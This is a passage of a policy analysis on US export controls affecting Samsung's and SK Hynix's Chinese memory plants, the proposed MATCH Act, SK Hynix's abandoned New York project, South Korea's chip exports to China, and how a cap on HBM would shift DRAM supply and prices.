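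A plant that can only maintain its existing equipment will gradually lose value, even if every machine works perfectly. Suppose a given amount of memory sells for $100 and costs $60 to make, and the price falls by 15 percent a year. After three years the price would be about $61, and a plant that never improved would still make a small profit. After four years the price would be about $52, and the plant would lose money on everything it sold. A competitor that cut its costs by 15 percent a year would keep its 40 percent margin. A shortage can hide the problem for a while, as it did when NAND prices rose from late 2025 until October 2026 and made even older production lines attractive.

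Samsung's plans for Xi'an seem to conflict with the ban on upgrades, because the company is installing its new 286-layer line in a year when its licence supposedly covers only maintenance. It may have bought the tools before its VEU status ended. Both companies sharply raised their investment in China in 2025, SK Hynix by 102 percent at Wuxi and 52 percent at Dalian, according to company figures cited in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Strong demand for memory could also explain some of that spending. The Xi'an upgrade may also be possible because the licences are looser than the announced policy, but outsiders cannot check this because the Commerce Department does not publish them.

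### The conditions on American subsidies

The US government has separate leverage over companies that accept its subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funds chipmakers to build plants in the United States. In December 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Samsung about $4.7 billion for its Texas plants and SK Hynix up to $458 million for its packaging plant in Indiana.

A company that takes such a subsidy may not materially expand its advanced chip production in China for ten years. The department's 2023 rule sets the threshold for a material expansion at 5 percent of a plant's capacity, or 10 percent for plants that make older chips. A company that breaks the condition may have to repay the whole award.

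These conditions are milder than the annual licences in that they allow ordinary equipment upgrades, and the 2023 rule defines expansion as adding cleanroom or other physical space. A company could therefore be free to move an existing production line to newer technology without losing its subsidy, but still be unable to obtain the American machines.

The subsidies also give Washington much less leverage over SK Hynix than the licences do. The company could repay the $458 million, but it could not buy American spare parts if the Commerce Department refused to license them.

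### Whether the MATCH Act would cover Korean plants

Congress is considering a tougher law on chipmaking equipment. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April. It would ban US sales to China of machines that China cannot yet make well or in sufficient numbers. American diplomats would press allies to adopt equivalent controls, and if an ally failed to do so in time, the United States would extend its own rules to that country's exports.

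The machines on the Senate's list matter a great deal to memory makers. They include immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etchers that can cut the very deep holes in tall NAND stacks, and the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM. The bill would also cut off every facility run by CXMT, YMTC and three other Chinese companies, according to the office of Senator Kim, one of the sponsors.

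In June 2026 Representative Baumgartner offered a different version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants from the countrywide ban, but they differ on several points that could affect Samsung and SK Hynix.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
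|---|---|---|
| Existing foreign-owned plants | Exempt from the countrywide ban | Exempt from the countrywide ban and from the list of restricted plants |
| Companies with technology agreements with CXMT or YMTC | Restricted | No such clause |
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

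The exemption would probably cover Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. It would not cover a fab that Samsung or SK Hynix built in China after the law took effect, and a plant sold to a Chinese company would lose the exemption. Dalian's second fab should qualify, because the building already exists and contains some machines.

The wording leaves some doubt, however. Both versions require the company that owns and operates the plant, and its ultimate parent, to be headquartered outside China. Samsung runs its Xi'an plant through a Chinese subsidiary. If regulators treated that subsidiary as the "company", the plant would fail the test even though its ultimate parent is in South Korea. Regulators would be unlikely to read the clause this way, because Congress evidently wants to spare foreign-owned plants, but Seoul would have good reason to ask for clearer language.

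A bigger danger is a clause in the Senate bill that would restrict any facility belonging to a company that has a joint venture, a technology transfer or collaboration agreement, or a "similar type of arrangement" with one of the listed Chinese chipmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly made patent licensing deals with YMTC that involve its method of bonding NAND wafers, according to Downing (2026), in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*. A patent licence might count as such an arrangement, and the bill does not distinguish between giving technology to YMTC and receiving it. If a licence does count, the exemption would help little, because it applies to the countrywide ban and not to the separate restrictions on listed facilities. The House amendment omits the clause.

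Samsung and SK Hynix would still need their annual licences even if their plants qualified for the exemption, because the Senate bill preserves the Commerce Department's existing powers.

The law could nevertheless help both companies. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) describes it as a burden on their plants in China, with much depending on the exemption, but also as a way of slowing their Chinese competitors. If CXMT and YMTC could not buy advanced machines, the Korean companies could keep their lead more easily. Korean toolmakers, however, could lose sales. Both versions of the law count any friendly country that makes the restricted equipment as an "allied supplier", so the US might tell South Korea to stop its toolmakers from selling to Chinese chipmakers.

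Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 8 December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. The other two, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, deal with sales of AI chips, not equipment for memory plants. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, backed the package on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has since called the MATCH Act too broad and warned that Congress may not settle it until 2027. The Dutch government is also lobbying against it for ASML.

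### The empty cleanroom at Dalian

The difference between maintaining and expanding a plant became a practical problem at Dalian in 2026. SK Hynix had finished the building for its second fab there, known as Mod B, in 2023. During the slump in memory prices, however, it installed only some of the machines and left part of the cleanroom empty.

By 2026 NAND was scarce and prices were rising. Solidigm, SK Hynix's US subsidiary, wanted to fill the empty space at Dalian with American machines. It also planned to invest about $45 billion in two NAND plants at Marcy, in upstate New York, and might eventually spend $100 billion there. The plan seemed likely to please the Trump administration. Extra production at Dalian would supply customers until the American plants were ready and help to pay for them.

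In late August, Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, presented the idea to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls. A source told Reuters that the officials seemed excited about the investment and eager to work out the details (*SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, AsiaOne, 2026). Over the next two months, Solidigm's executives met with the department almost ten times and repeatedly rewrote their licence applications with its help.

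On 14 October Reuters reported that Solidigm had made the American project conditional on approval for the Dalian machines. SK Hynix replied that it was installing equipment in Mod B in close consultation with the US government and with its approval, and was not seeking to expand capacity.

SK Hynix's denial is consistent with its plan to raise production if capacity means cleanroom space. The company argued that it was putting machines into a room it already had, not constructing a new facility. The 2023 subsidy rule similarly ties expansion to physical space. But if capacity means the number of wafers a site can process, the project was an expansion, because a fully equipped second fab would raise Dalian's capacity by half.

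Kessler's view was closer to the second definition. At a meeting in late October he repeated that the United States did not want to send more American tools to China for upgrades or extra capacity. The August 2025 policy supports his view, because it promised licences for existing operations, and the empty part of Mod B had never operated. People familiar with the talks said Solidigm wanted to develop more sophisticated NAND at Dalian, so the project arguably broke the rule against upgrades as well.

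Commerce never formally refused the application. Talks on a 2027 licence to keep the existing Dalian operation supplied continued separately, which suggests officials were trying to apply the distinction consistently. The Treasury would also have had to waive US restrictions on outbound investment before the company could buy the tools, presumably because Solidigm is an American company. Treasury officials said they would wait for Commerce. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, thought the decision would ultimately need "a green light from the White House".

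*SK Hynix's China plans pose test for US semiconductor investment goals* (Lee, 2026) observed in October that the dispute put two American policies in conflict. Washington wanted Korean companies to build in the United States and also wanted to keep advanced equipment out of China. Solidigm's proposal would have advanced the first aim but set back the second somewhat.

Solidigm told New York state officials on 3 December that it was abandoning the project, and gave up its option to lease the land, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). The next day, a source told Reuters that Washington had still not granted the extra licences. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. Solidigm said it was still considering sites around the world for a NAND plant and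 had made no decision.

The missing licences were probably a major cause, but not the only one. On 23 October, SK Hynix had suspended its plan to raise money by listing Solidigm's shares, citing market conditions, after South Korean authorities expressed concern about the effect on its shareholders. A federal tax credit for the project was due to expire at the end of the year. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). One of its sources said the slowdown had contributed to the decision. A quick approval in September might have saved the project, but by December it might well have been too late.

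Tian Feng, the president of a Chinese research institute, told the Global Times that long delays can ruin a large project even without a formal rejection. The newspaper has an interest in presenting American controls as self-defeating, but the Dalian case supports Tian's point, because the Commerce Department stopped the company from filling Mod B without formally refusing permission.

### What Washington could offer or withdraw

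Washington's permissions therefore already limit how much memory Korean companies can make in China. In negotiations over a cap on AI chips, the US could also use them to persuade South Korea to accept limits on HBM. It could offer the machines for Mod B, permission to upgrade, or licences that last several years, or threaten to make the next annual licence more restrictive.

The safest concession would be to let Dalian or Xi'an produce more NAND, because that would not undermine a limit on accelerators or HBM. Washington would have to give up some of its other aims, because it would be allowing more American equipment into China and making an exception to Kessler's policy. An offer to modernise Wuxi would be riskier, because a more advanced DRAM plant would be better able to make HBM dies.

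SK Hynix wanted the Dalian permission enough to tie a $45 billion project to it. The company also expected the New York plants to make money, so that figure doesn't measure what the permission was worth. Extra capacity is also less attractive than it was in September because the NAND market has weakened. Washington's offer would be worth most in a shortage, when Korean companies would also lose the most from a cap on HBM.

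A threat to withdraw the licences altogether would be powerful but damaging to carry out. If Wuxi and Dalian ran short of parts, SK Hynix could lose more than a third of both its DRAM and its NAND output. American toolmakers would lose sales, and SK Hynix's American customers would suffer in a market where Micron's chief executive has warned that memory shortages could get worse in 2027 and 2028. Washington could apply pressure with less damage by cutting the quantities in an annual licence, or by delaying approvals as it did at Dalian.

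The Trump administration may prefer to use this leverage to get Korean chipmakers to build factories in the United States. It has been pressing them to do so, and on 4 December President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies without American factories. If Washington used the equipment licences for this purpose, it would have less to offer in return for a cap.

Any American promise would also have to last. Washington revoked the plants' VEU status after about two years, even though it had no expiry date. A cap might bind South Korea for much longer, so Seoul would want more than another annual licence in return. Congress could provide a firmer guarantee by writing the permissions into law. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that no future president could undo the bill's controls alone, and the same would be true of a law that guaranteed equipment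 for the Korean plants. The current versions of the bill only exempt the plants from new restrictions, so the Commerce Department could still change their licences every year.

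## China as a buyer of Korean chips

South Korea appears to have much more at stake in its Chinese customers than in the three plants. In October 2026 alone, South Korea shipped $24.46 billion of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, more than three times the book value of SK Hynix's long-term assets in China. But many of those chips leave China inside phones and computers, and during a shortage Samsung and SK Hynix could sell many of the others elsewhere. The export figures therefore probably overstate the sales that Beijing could take away.

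### How large the Chinese share is

South Korea exported a record $62.98 billion of chips in November 2026 (The Korea Times, *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales*, 2026). Chips made up 51.8 percent of all exports that month (손, *반도체 수출 5000억弗 눈앞…내년 호황의 복병은 '가격'*, 2026). The government publishes the breakdown of chip exports by destination about two weeks after the monthly total, in a separate report on information and communications technology (ICT) goods, so the latest breakdown is for October.

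About half of Korea's chip exports (52.3 percent) went to China in August 2026, according to 권 (2026), *수출 절반이 반도체인데, 그 절반은 중국행…커지는 '쏠림 리스크'*. By October the share had fallen to 43.3 percent, based on the figures in 박 (2026), *AI 반도체 호황에 ICT 수출 증가율 첫 200% 돌파*. The 2025 amounts in the table below follow from the growth rates in the same two articles.

| Month | Chip exports to the world | To mainland China and Hong Kong | Share |
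|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $15.1 billion | $6.1 billion | 40 percent |
| October 2025 | $15.7 billion | $6.2 billion | 40 percent |
| August 2026 | $46.67 billion | $24.41 billion | 52.3 percent |
| October 2026 | $56.47 billion | $24.46 billion | 43.3 percent |

South Korea's chip exports grew by $9.8 billion between August and October. Almost all of the increase went to countries other than China, though Chinese customers' spending did not fall. The United States received 18 percent of the exports in October, up from about 8 percent a year earlier.

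China's share of Korean chip exports in August 2026 was high for recent years but low for the past decade. AMRO reports that mainland China and Hong Kong took around 60 percent of these exports over the past decade, while the Korean figures imply 40 percent by autumn 2025. AMRO uses international trade databases, so differences in definition may explain part of the gap. But TechNews' *韓銀：半導體對台出口增加，形成 AI 半導體供應鏈* (2026) reports that the Bank of Korea also found a fall in chip exports to China, along with a sharp rise in those to Taiwan. The bank linked the change to the AI supply chain that runs through Nvidia, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

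The general trade report and the ICT report appear to count the same chips. *반도체 603억달러 '질주'…韓 수출 1조달러 시대 가시권* (박, 2026) gives September chip exports of $60.3 billion from the trade report, and *S. Korea's ICT exports hit record high in September amid AI boom* (Xinhua, 2026) gives $60.33 billion from the ICT report. Both show growth of 262.8 percent.

The October split is also consistent with South Korea's total ICT exports to mainland China and Hong Kong, which were $27.21 billion that month. Chips are only part of that total, so China's share of the $56.47 billion in chip exports could not have exceeded 48 percent. In September, when ICT exports to China were $30.4 billion, its share of chip exports was at most about 50 percent by the same reasoning. If other ICT exports to China were worth as much in September as in October, the share was about 46 percent.

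The official chip figures leave out memory that Korean companies sell as finished storage drives, which the government counts as computer equipment. Drives made up about 94 percent of South Korea's $5.99 billion of computer exports in October. Of those exports, $0.6 billion went to China and Hong Kong and $3.92 billion went to the United States. Adding computer equipment to chips lowers China's share from 43 to 40 percent.

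### Where the chips end up

Export figures show only where a chip goes first. Judging how much of Korea's chip sales Beijing could threaten also requires knowing where people use the finished product and whose decisions the sale depends on. Suppose Samsung makes a DRAM chip at Pyeongtaek and sends it to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells it to a factory in Shenzhen. The factory puts it in a laptop for an American brand, and someone in Ohio buys the laptop. The trade figures record a sale to Hong Kong, but the final user is in the United States, and the American brand may have chosen Samsung's chip. Beijing could still interfere, because the chip has to pass through a Chinese factory.

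Hong Kong must account for a large part of this trade. South Korea exported $26.98 billion of goods of all kinds to mainland China in October, according to Global Times' *South Korea's ICT exports to Chinese mainland, HK jump 213.1% in Oct* (2026). That is $0.23 billion less than its ICT exports to the mainland and Hong Kong combined. Hong Kong's ICT purchases must therefore have exceeded South Korea's non-ICT exports to the mainland, such as chemicals, machinery and cosmetics, by about $0.23 billion. Those non-ICT exports are probably worth several billion dollars a month, so Hong Kong probably bought several billion dollars of ICT goods.

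Hong Kong manufactures little and re-exports most of its imports. By volume, its imports from South Korea were 67.2 percent higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, and its exports to the mainland were 31.2 percent higher (Hong Kong government, 2026). These figures cover all goods, so they do not measure how many Korean chips entered the mainland. Hong Kong's exports to the United States, Taiwan and Vietnam grew faster than those to the mainland.

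Chinese import records are consistent with this. *한국, 중국 수입시장 6개월 연속 1위···미국선 6위로* (문, 2026) reports that China imported $236.2 billion of Korean goods from January to September 2026. That equals 29 percent of South Korea's worldwide exports in those months, compared with the mainland's 23 percent share in Korean records for October. Part of the difference is probably because Chinese customs records goods by the country where they were made, even if they arrive through Hong Kong. The periods also differ, and import values usually include freight.

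Some chips leave China once factories there have built them into other products. The Bank of Korea traced the routes by which Korean chips reach the United States and found that about 17.0 percent go through China and 18.6 percent through Southeast Asia, which has overtaken China (최, 2026, *한국 반도체 수출 경로, 중국서 아세안으로 전환…한국은행 보고서*). As assembly moves to Southeast Asia, South Korea's exports to China can fall even if the final customers stay the same.

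An earlier Bank of Korea study, from May 2023, estimated final use directly. Phones accounted for 44 percent of demand for Korean chips and servers for 20.6 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korean Semiconductor Depends on Recovery of Chinese Smartphone Consumption*. The United States and China had about equal shares of phone demand, and the United States dominated server demand. China's share of final use in those two markets was therefore less than half, while it received around 60 percent of shipments by AMRO's count.

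The AI boom has since raised demand for server memory, which probably increased the American share of final use further. But China is also building data centres quickly. Its AI computing capacity rose 177 percent in the year to June 2026, according to official figures in the Global Times. No recent estimate of final use covers this growth, so the 2023 study is only a rough guide.

Export figures also include a company's shipments to its own plants abroad. If SK Hynix sends NAND wafers from Korea to its Chongqing plant for packaging, South Korea records an export to China even though no Chinese customer has bought them. SK Hynix may then sell the packaged chips in the United States.

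South Korea's export figures, however, omit the chips that the Korean plants in China sell to local customers, because those chips are made and sold within China. Some of the Xi'an plant's revenue, for example, presumably comes from Chinese buyers. Beijing could threaten those sales as well, so the export figures leave out part of what the two companies could lose.

### Whose decisions the income depends on

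Beijing has the most control over sales to Chinese companies whose products stay in China. It could tell a state-owned telecoms company or a large cloud provider to stop buying Korean memory, and the company would probably comply if it could find another supplier. An American laptop brand with a factory in China would be harder to direct, because it could move its orders to Vietnam. Cutting off the factory's supply of Korean memory would also put Chinese workers out of work.

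A lost sale matters less if another customer wants the same chip. In late October, SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM capacity was effectively sold out until 2029, counting both signed contracts and purchases that customers were still negotiating, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The contracts, with 14 large customers, usually run for five years and include deposits. They cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, also reported.

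If Chinese companies cancelled their DRAM orders in such a market, SK Hynix could probably sell most of the chips to other buyers. It might have to accept a lower price, and a customer might need months to test a new part. SK Hynix also said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, but it was answering a question about HBM, so the shortage of ordinary DRAM may be milder. Buyers tend to order more than they need in a shortage, and some of those extra orders would disappear once supplies improved.

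NAND would be harder to sell elsewhere. SK Hynix did not include it in the statement about being sold out, and 손 reports that the contract price of a common type fell by 8 percent in November. TrendForce expects further falls, partly because Chinese cloud companies are ordering fewer storage drives for their data centres. South Korea is losing this income because of the companies' commercial decisions, without any instruction from Beijing.

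If Samsung and SK Hynix lost a sale they could not replace, their profit would fall by almost as much as their revenue, because most of a fab's costs are fixed. In the third quarter of 2026, operating profit was about 80 percent of revenue at SK Hynix and about 72 percent at Samsung's chip division, according to *수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다* (권, 2026).

American decisions can affect Korean income just as much. The Bank of Korea estimated that if large US technology companies slowed their spending on AI in 2027, South Korea's chip exports would be $50 billion to $100 billion below its earlier forecast, according to 中财网's *韩国央行紧急警告* (2026). That is as much as South Korea sends to China and Hong Kong in two to four months at the October rate. A cap that led American companies to build fewer data centres could have a similar effect, so the South Korean government would have to weigh that loss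 as well as any punishment from China.

### Higher prices, not many more chips

The surge in chip exports during 2026 came mainly from higher prices. Exports from January to October were $396.8 billion, 2.9 times as much as in the same months of 2025. From April 2025 to October 2026, the contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip for PCs rose from $1.65 to $27.50. 김양팽, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, told 권 that export volumes had also grown, but prices had contributed more. The Bank of Korea reached the same conclusion in August, according to *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체* (임 and 이, 2026).

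The November figures allow a rough estimate of the change in shipments. 손 reports that memory exports were worth $56.96 billion, about 4.5 times as much as a year earlier. The price of a common DDR5 chip was 2.6 times as high, and that of a common NAND chip 5.4 times as high. The companies would have shipped about 70 percent more chips than a year earlier if all memory prices had risen as much as DDR5's, and about 18 percent fewer if they had risen as much as NAND's. The true figure probably lies between the two, but neither benchmark includes HBM. SK Hynix's fabs were already running at full capacity, so a very large increase in volume is unlikely.

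The value of South Korea's chip shipments to mainland China and Hong Kong rose by 292.0 percent in the year to October. The price of the 8-gigabit DRAM chip rose by 292.9 percent, according to 박 (2026), in *반도체 수출 259% 폭증…10월 ICT 수출 703억 달러 '역대 최대'*. If Chinese customers had bought only that chip, they would have bought the same number as a year earlier and paid nearly four times as much. They buy many kinds of memory, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but it shows how misleading dollar figures can be as a measure of how many chips China buys.

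Hong Kong's import figures don't fit this account so well. In May, the unit price of its imports from South Korea was up only 24.3 percent from a year earlier, while the volume was up 67.2 percent. The figures also cover other goods, which would dilute any rise in chip prices, and statisticians may count a chip that stores more data as a larger volume. Even so, the amount of Korean memory passing through Hong Kong may have grown.

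Price changes can also raise China's share even if no more chips go there. Suppose South Korea sells $60 of ordinary memory, half of it to China, and $40 of HBM, none of it to China. China's share is 30 percent. If the price of ordinary memory triples while the HBM price stays the same, China pays $90 out of a total of $220, and its share rises to 41 percent. This effect probably helped raise China's share between the autumn of 2025 and August 2026, because Chinese customers buy mostly ordinary memory.

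The process could also reverse. The Bank of Korea reported in November that major forecasters expect ordinary memory prices to start falling as early as the first half of 2027, while HBM prices continue to rise. New production should reach the market, and phone and PC makers may buy less memory because it is so expensive. China would then account for a smaller share of Korean chip income, even if its factories used as much Korean memory as before.

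That would not necessarily mean a slump in South Korea's total chip exports. The Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade forecasts that they will grow 29.9 percent in 2027, to about $669 billion, with both volume and value rising. The Bank of Korea's more pessimistic scenario combines delays in AI investment, tighter financing and more Chinese memory production. Memory prices in that scenario would be 15 percent below the bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51 percent below it in 2028, according to *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* (홍, 2026). If prices fell to half their October level, the chips that South Korea exported to China that month for $24.5 billion would bring in about $12 billion.

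In October 2026, chips sent to China and Hong Kong made up 21 percent of all South Korea's exports. 김양팽 considers chips' current share of the country's exports unusual and expects it to fall once the shortage eases. Seoul would therefore be unwise to judge a cap lasting many years by the 2026 figures. But if the government had to respond to a proposed cap within weeks, it and its voters would see the current figures, which are high enough to cause alarm.

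### Which sales a cap would touch

A cap on AI accelerators and HBM would directly affect very few of the chips South Korea sends to China. US rules already restrict HBM sales there, and the HBM that SK Hynix and Samsung make for Nvidia's accelerators goes largely to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it. If an accelerator later reached China under an American licence, its HBM would still appear in Korean records as an export to Taiwan. South Korea's ICT exports to Taiwan were $7.64 billion in October, less than a third of those to China and Hong Kong.

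A cap could still reduce Chinese demand for ordinary memory, because AI servers also need DRAM and storage drives. If a quarter of the chips South Korea sends to China went into AI data centres there, and a cap halved the number of new servers, Korean chip sales to China would fall by an eighth, or about $3.1 billion a month at October prices. Both fractions are guesses, and the companies could sell much of that memory to other customers unless the cap had reduced demand everywhere.

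The rest of the trade would be at risk only if Beijing retaliated or if the cap came with wider trade rules, such as the draft treaty's restrictions on sales to countries that do not join.

| Chips South Korea sends to China and Hong Kong | Effect of a cap on accelerators and HBM | What Chinese retaliation could affect |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Direct, but US rules leave little to lose | Very little |
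| Ordinary memory for Chinese AI servers | Indirect, if China builds fewer servers | Most of it, if buyers can find other suppliers |
| Ordinary memory for other products used in China | None | Most of it, if buyers can find other suppliers |
| Ordinary memory for foreign brands' products | None | Some of it, at a cost to Chinese factories |
| Chips for the Korean companies' own plants | None | All of it, because the plants are in China |

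How much South Korean companies would lose from Chinese retaliation depends on the memory market. Suppose that Beijing stopped Chinese companies from buying 40 percent of the chips that South Korea now ships to China and Hong Kong. At October prices, the blocked chips would be worth $9.8 billion a month. In a shortage, the Korean companies might sell three-quarters of them elsewhere at a 10 percent discount and lose about $3.2 billion a month. In a glut, prices might be half as high, which would reduce the chips' value to $4.9 billion, but the companies would lose about $4.2 billion of that if they could sell only a quarter of the chips, at a 40 percent discount.

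These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why high exports to China do not necessarily make South Korea highly vulnerable. South Korea earns the most from China when memory is scarce, which is also when Chinese factories would find Korean chips hardest to replace. In a glut, South Korea would have less income to lose, but Beijing could carry out the threat more easily. Chinese memory makers such as CXMT and YMTC would also have more chips to offer the customers that Samsung and SK Hynix lost.

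## What limits on HBM and leading-edge logic would do to Korean production and income

A moderate cap on HBM would probably cost Samsung and SK Hynix less than it first appears, because they could turn most of the spare wafers into ordinary DRAM, which earned more per wafer than HBM in 2026. The bigger danger to their income is that the extra supply would lower the price of ordinary DRAM, which brings in far more money than HBM does. A limit on leading-edge logic would also hurt them by reducing demand for HBM, since nobody buys it without processors to attach it to.

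### How HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for wafers

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same production lines (S&P Global, 2026), so a company that makes more of one has less capacity for the other. Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, told a conference in August 2026 that HBM takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same amount of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. TrendForce puts the ratio at three to four (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

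HBM needs the extra area for speed. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, which are blocks of memory cells that can work at the same time, while a DDR5 die has 32. More banks need more wiring and power lines, and the vertical connections between dies also take up space. Sreeramaneni said the gap was "definitely not getting better", because each generation of HBM is faster and has more layers.

Industry totals point to a similar ratio. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* reports that TrendForce expected HBM to use 22 percent of the wafers at the three largest DRAM makers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9 percent of the memory. Those shares imply that HBM needs about 2.9 times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM.

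A cap on HBM would free wafers for ordinary DRAM. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry processes 100 DRAM wafers, 25 of them for HBM, and that HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. A cap that cut HBM output by a fifth would free 5 wafers, raising the supply of ordinary DRAM from 75 wafers to 80, or by 6.7 percent. Total DRAM supply, measured in bits, would grow by 4 percent.

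The effect grows as HBM takes a larger share of DRAM wafers. Samsung executive Kim Taewoo expects HBM's share of the world's DRAM wafer capacity to rise from about 20 percent to nearly 30 percent in 2027, according to 卜, in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*. At a 30 percent share, cutting HBM by a fifth would raise the supply of ordinary DRAM by 8.6 percent.

Even freezing Samsung's HBM production at its 2026 level would free about 70,000 wafers a month for other products in 2027. Industry estimates cited by 卜 show production growing from about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 250,000 in 2027.

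### Prices and margins at the end of 2026

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found HBM selling at close to the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM, although it cost roughly three times as much to make. The HBM3E generation had once sold for four to five times the price of server DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Tom's Hardware still gave a ratio of five in August 2026, but that figure was out of date by then.

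| Price per gigabit | 2026 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, all generations | $1.67 on average | $3.70 on average |
| HBM4 | At least $2.05 | $3 to $5.50 |
| DDR5, 16-gigabit chip | $3.19 in November | $3.45 to $4.17 by the end of the year |

The HBM prices are TrendForce's, as reported by Sean. The DDR5 price is the November contract price of $51 a chip divided by 16 gigabits. The contract price is from 박 (2026), *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. The 2027 range for DDR5 is based on the assumption that its price follows TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for ordinary DRAM, listed in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

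Because HBM needs three times as much area as DDR5, it would have to sell for about $9.56 a gigabit to match DDR5's November revenue per wafer. The forecast average for 2027 is well below that. The November price probably exaggerates the gap, however, because large customers with long contracts may pay less for DDR5. TrendForce, in a more cautious comparison that also accounts for die size and yield, found that DDR5 server modules overtook HBM in both revenue per wafer and profitability in the first quarter of 2026.

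Samsung confirmed the reversal on its April earnings call, according to Digital Today. Samsung and SK Hynix publish profit margins for their chip businesses as a whole, not for HBM separately, so outsiders are more certain of the gap's direction than of its size.

*내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점* (권, 2026) attributes the reversal mainly to the companies usually setting HBM prices once a year and ordinary DRAM prices every quarter. When ordinary DRAM prices soared in 2026, HBM prices stayed at the levels agreed earlier. The 2027 contracts let HBM prices catch up. A cap imposed during 2027 would at first cut HBM revenue in proportion to output, because HBM prices could not rise until the next round of talks.

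Price forecasts for memory can be unreliable. In November 2018 an industry statistics group expected world memory revenue to fall by 0.3 percent the next year, but it fell by 32.6 percent, according to Silicon Almanac.

### How far the lines can switch back

Chipmakers have already shown that they can move wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM. TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* relayed a report that Samsung planned to free around 80,000 wafers a month for DDR5 modules, which is more than it would have to redirect under a freeze at the 2026 level. In July 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly giving their flexible capacity to DDR5 and other ordinary memory while still making the HBM they had promised customers (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*).

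The machines that stack and test HBM are harder to reuse for ordinary DRAM, which is stacked only in some very large server modules. Sean reports that TrendForce expects Samsung's capacity to make the vertical connections for HBM to grow from 180,000 wafers a month to 280,000 by the end of 2027, and SK Hynix's from 200,000 to 260,000. A strict cap would leave much of that new equipment idle.

In November 2026, SK Hynix was discussing orders for more machines to bond, cut and inspect HBM4, and it planned to have them fully running in the first half of 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*. The longer governments take to agree on a cap, the more of this equipment SK Hynix will own when the cap begins, and the more Seoul would have to pay if it chose to compensate the company.

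Switching also takes time. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, by mkwsemiconductors, points out that HBM dies have their own designs, so a company cannot sell unfinished HBM wafers as DDR5. It has to start new wafers with a different pattern, wait months for them to pass through the fab, and have enough capacity to test and package the ordinary chips. An abrupt cap would therefore temporarily reduce output even if the companies eventually moved all their HBM wafer capacity to other chips.

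Contracts are another obstacle to a cap. Samsung told investors that it had sold all the HBM it could supply in 2027, and SK Hynix had also settled volumes and prices with its main customers. A government order to produce less would probably excuse the companies from some of these commitments, but they might have to return deposits. Samsung also intends to put up to 70 percent of its memory capacity under long-term contracts (박 and 박, 2026, *HBM 본궤도 오르고 장기계약 탄탄… 年 영업익 370조 넘본다*). A cap that started at the end of a contract year, with several months' notice, would do much less damage than one that started in the middle.

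### Who would buy the extra DRAM

Buyers would be easy to find in a market like that of late 2026. *범용D램 공급난 내년 지속… 삼전닉스 가격협상력 커진다* (박, 2026) reports that in September customers waited up to 52 weeks for high-capacity server DDR5 and Samsung had less than ten days' stock of DRAM. Micron's chief operating officer, Manish Bhatia, said that DRAM limited the supply of data centres more than logic chips or electricity did.

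Phone and PC makers would want some of it too. Chipmakers have been moving capacity to server memory because it is more profitable, which has left less for phones. TrendForce expects smartphone production to fall by 7.8 percent in 2027 and laptop production by 10.6 percent, according to Sean. Cheaper memory would help these manufacturers recover.

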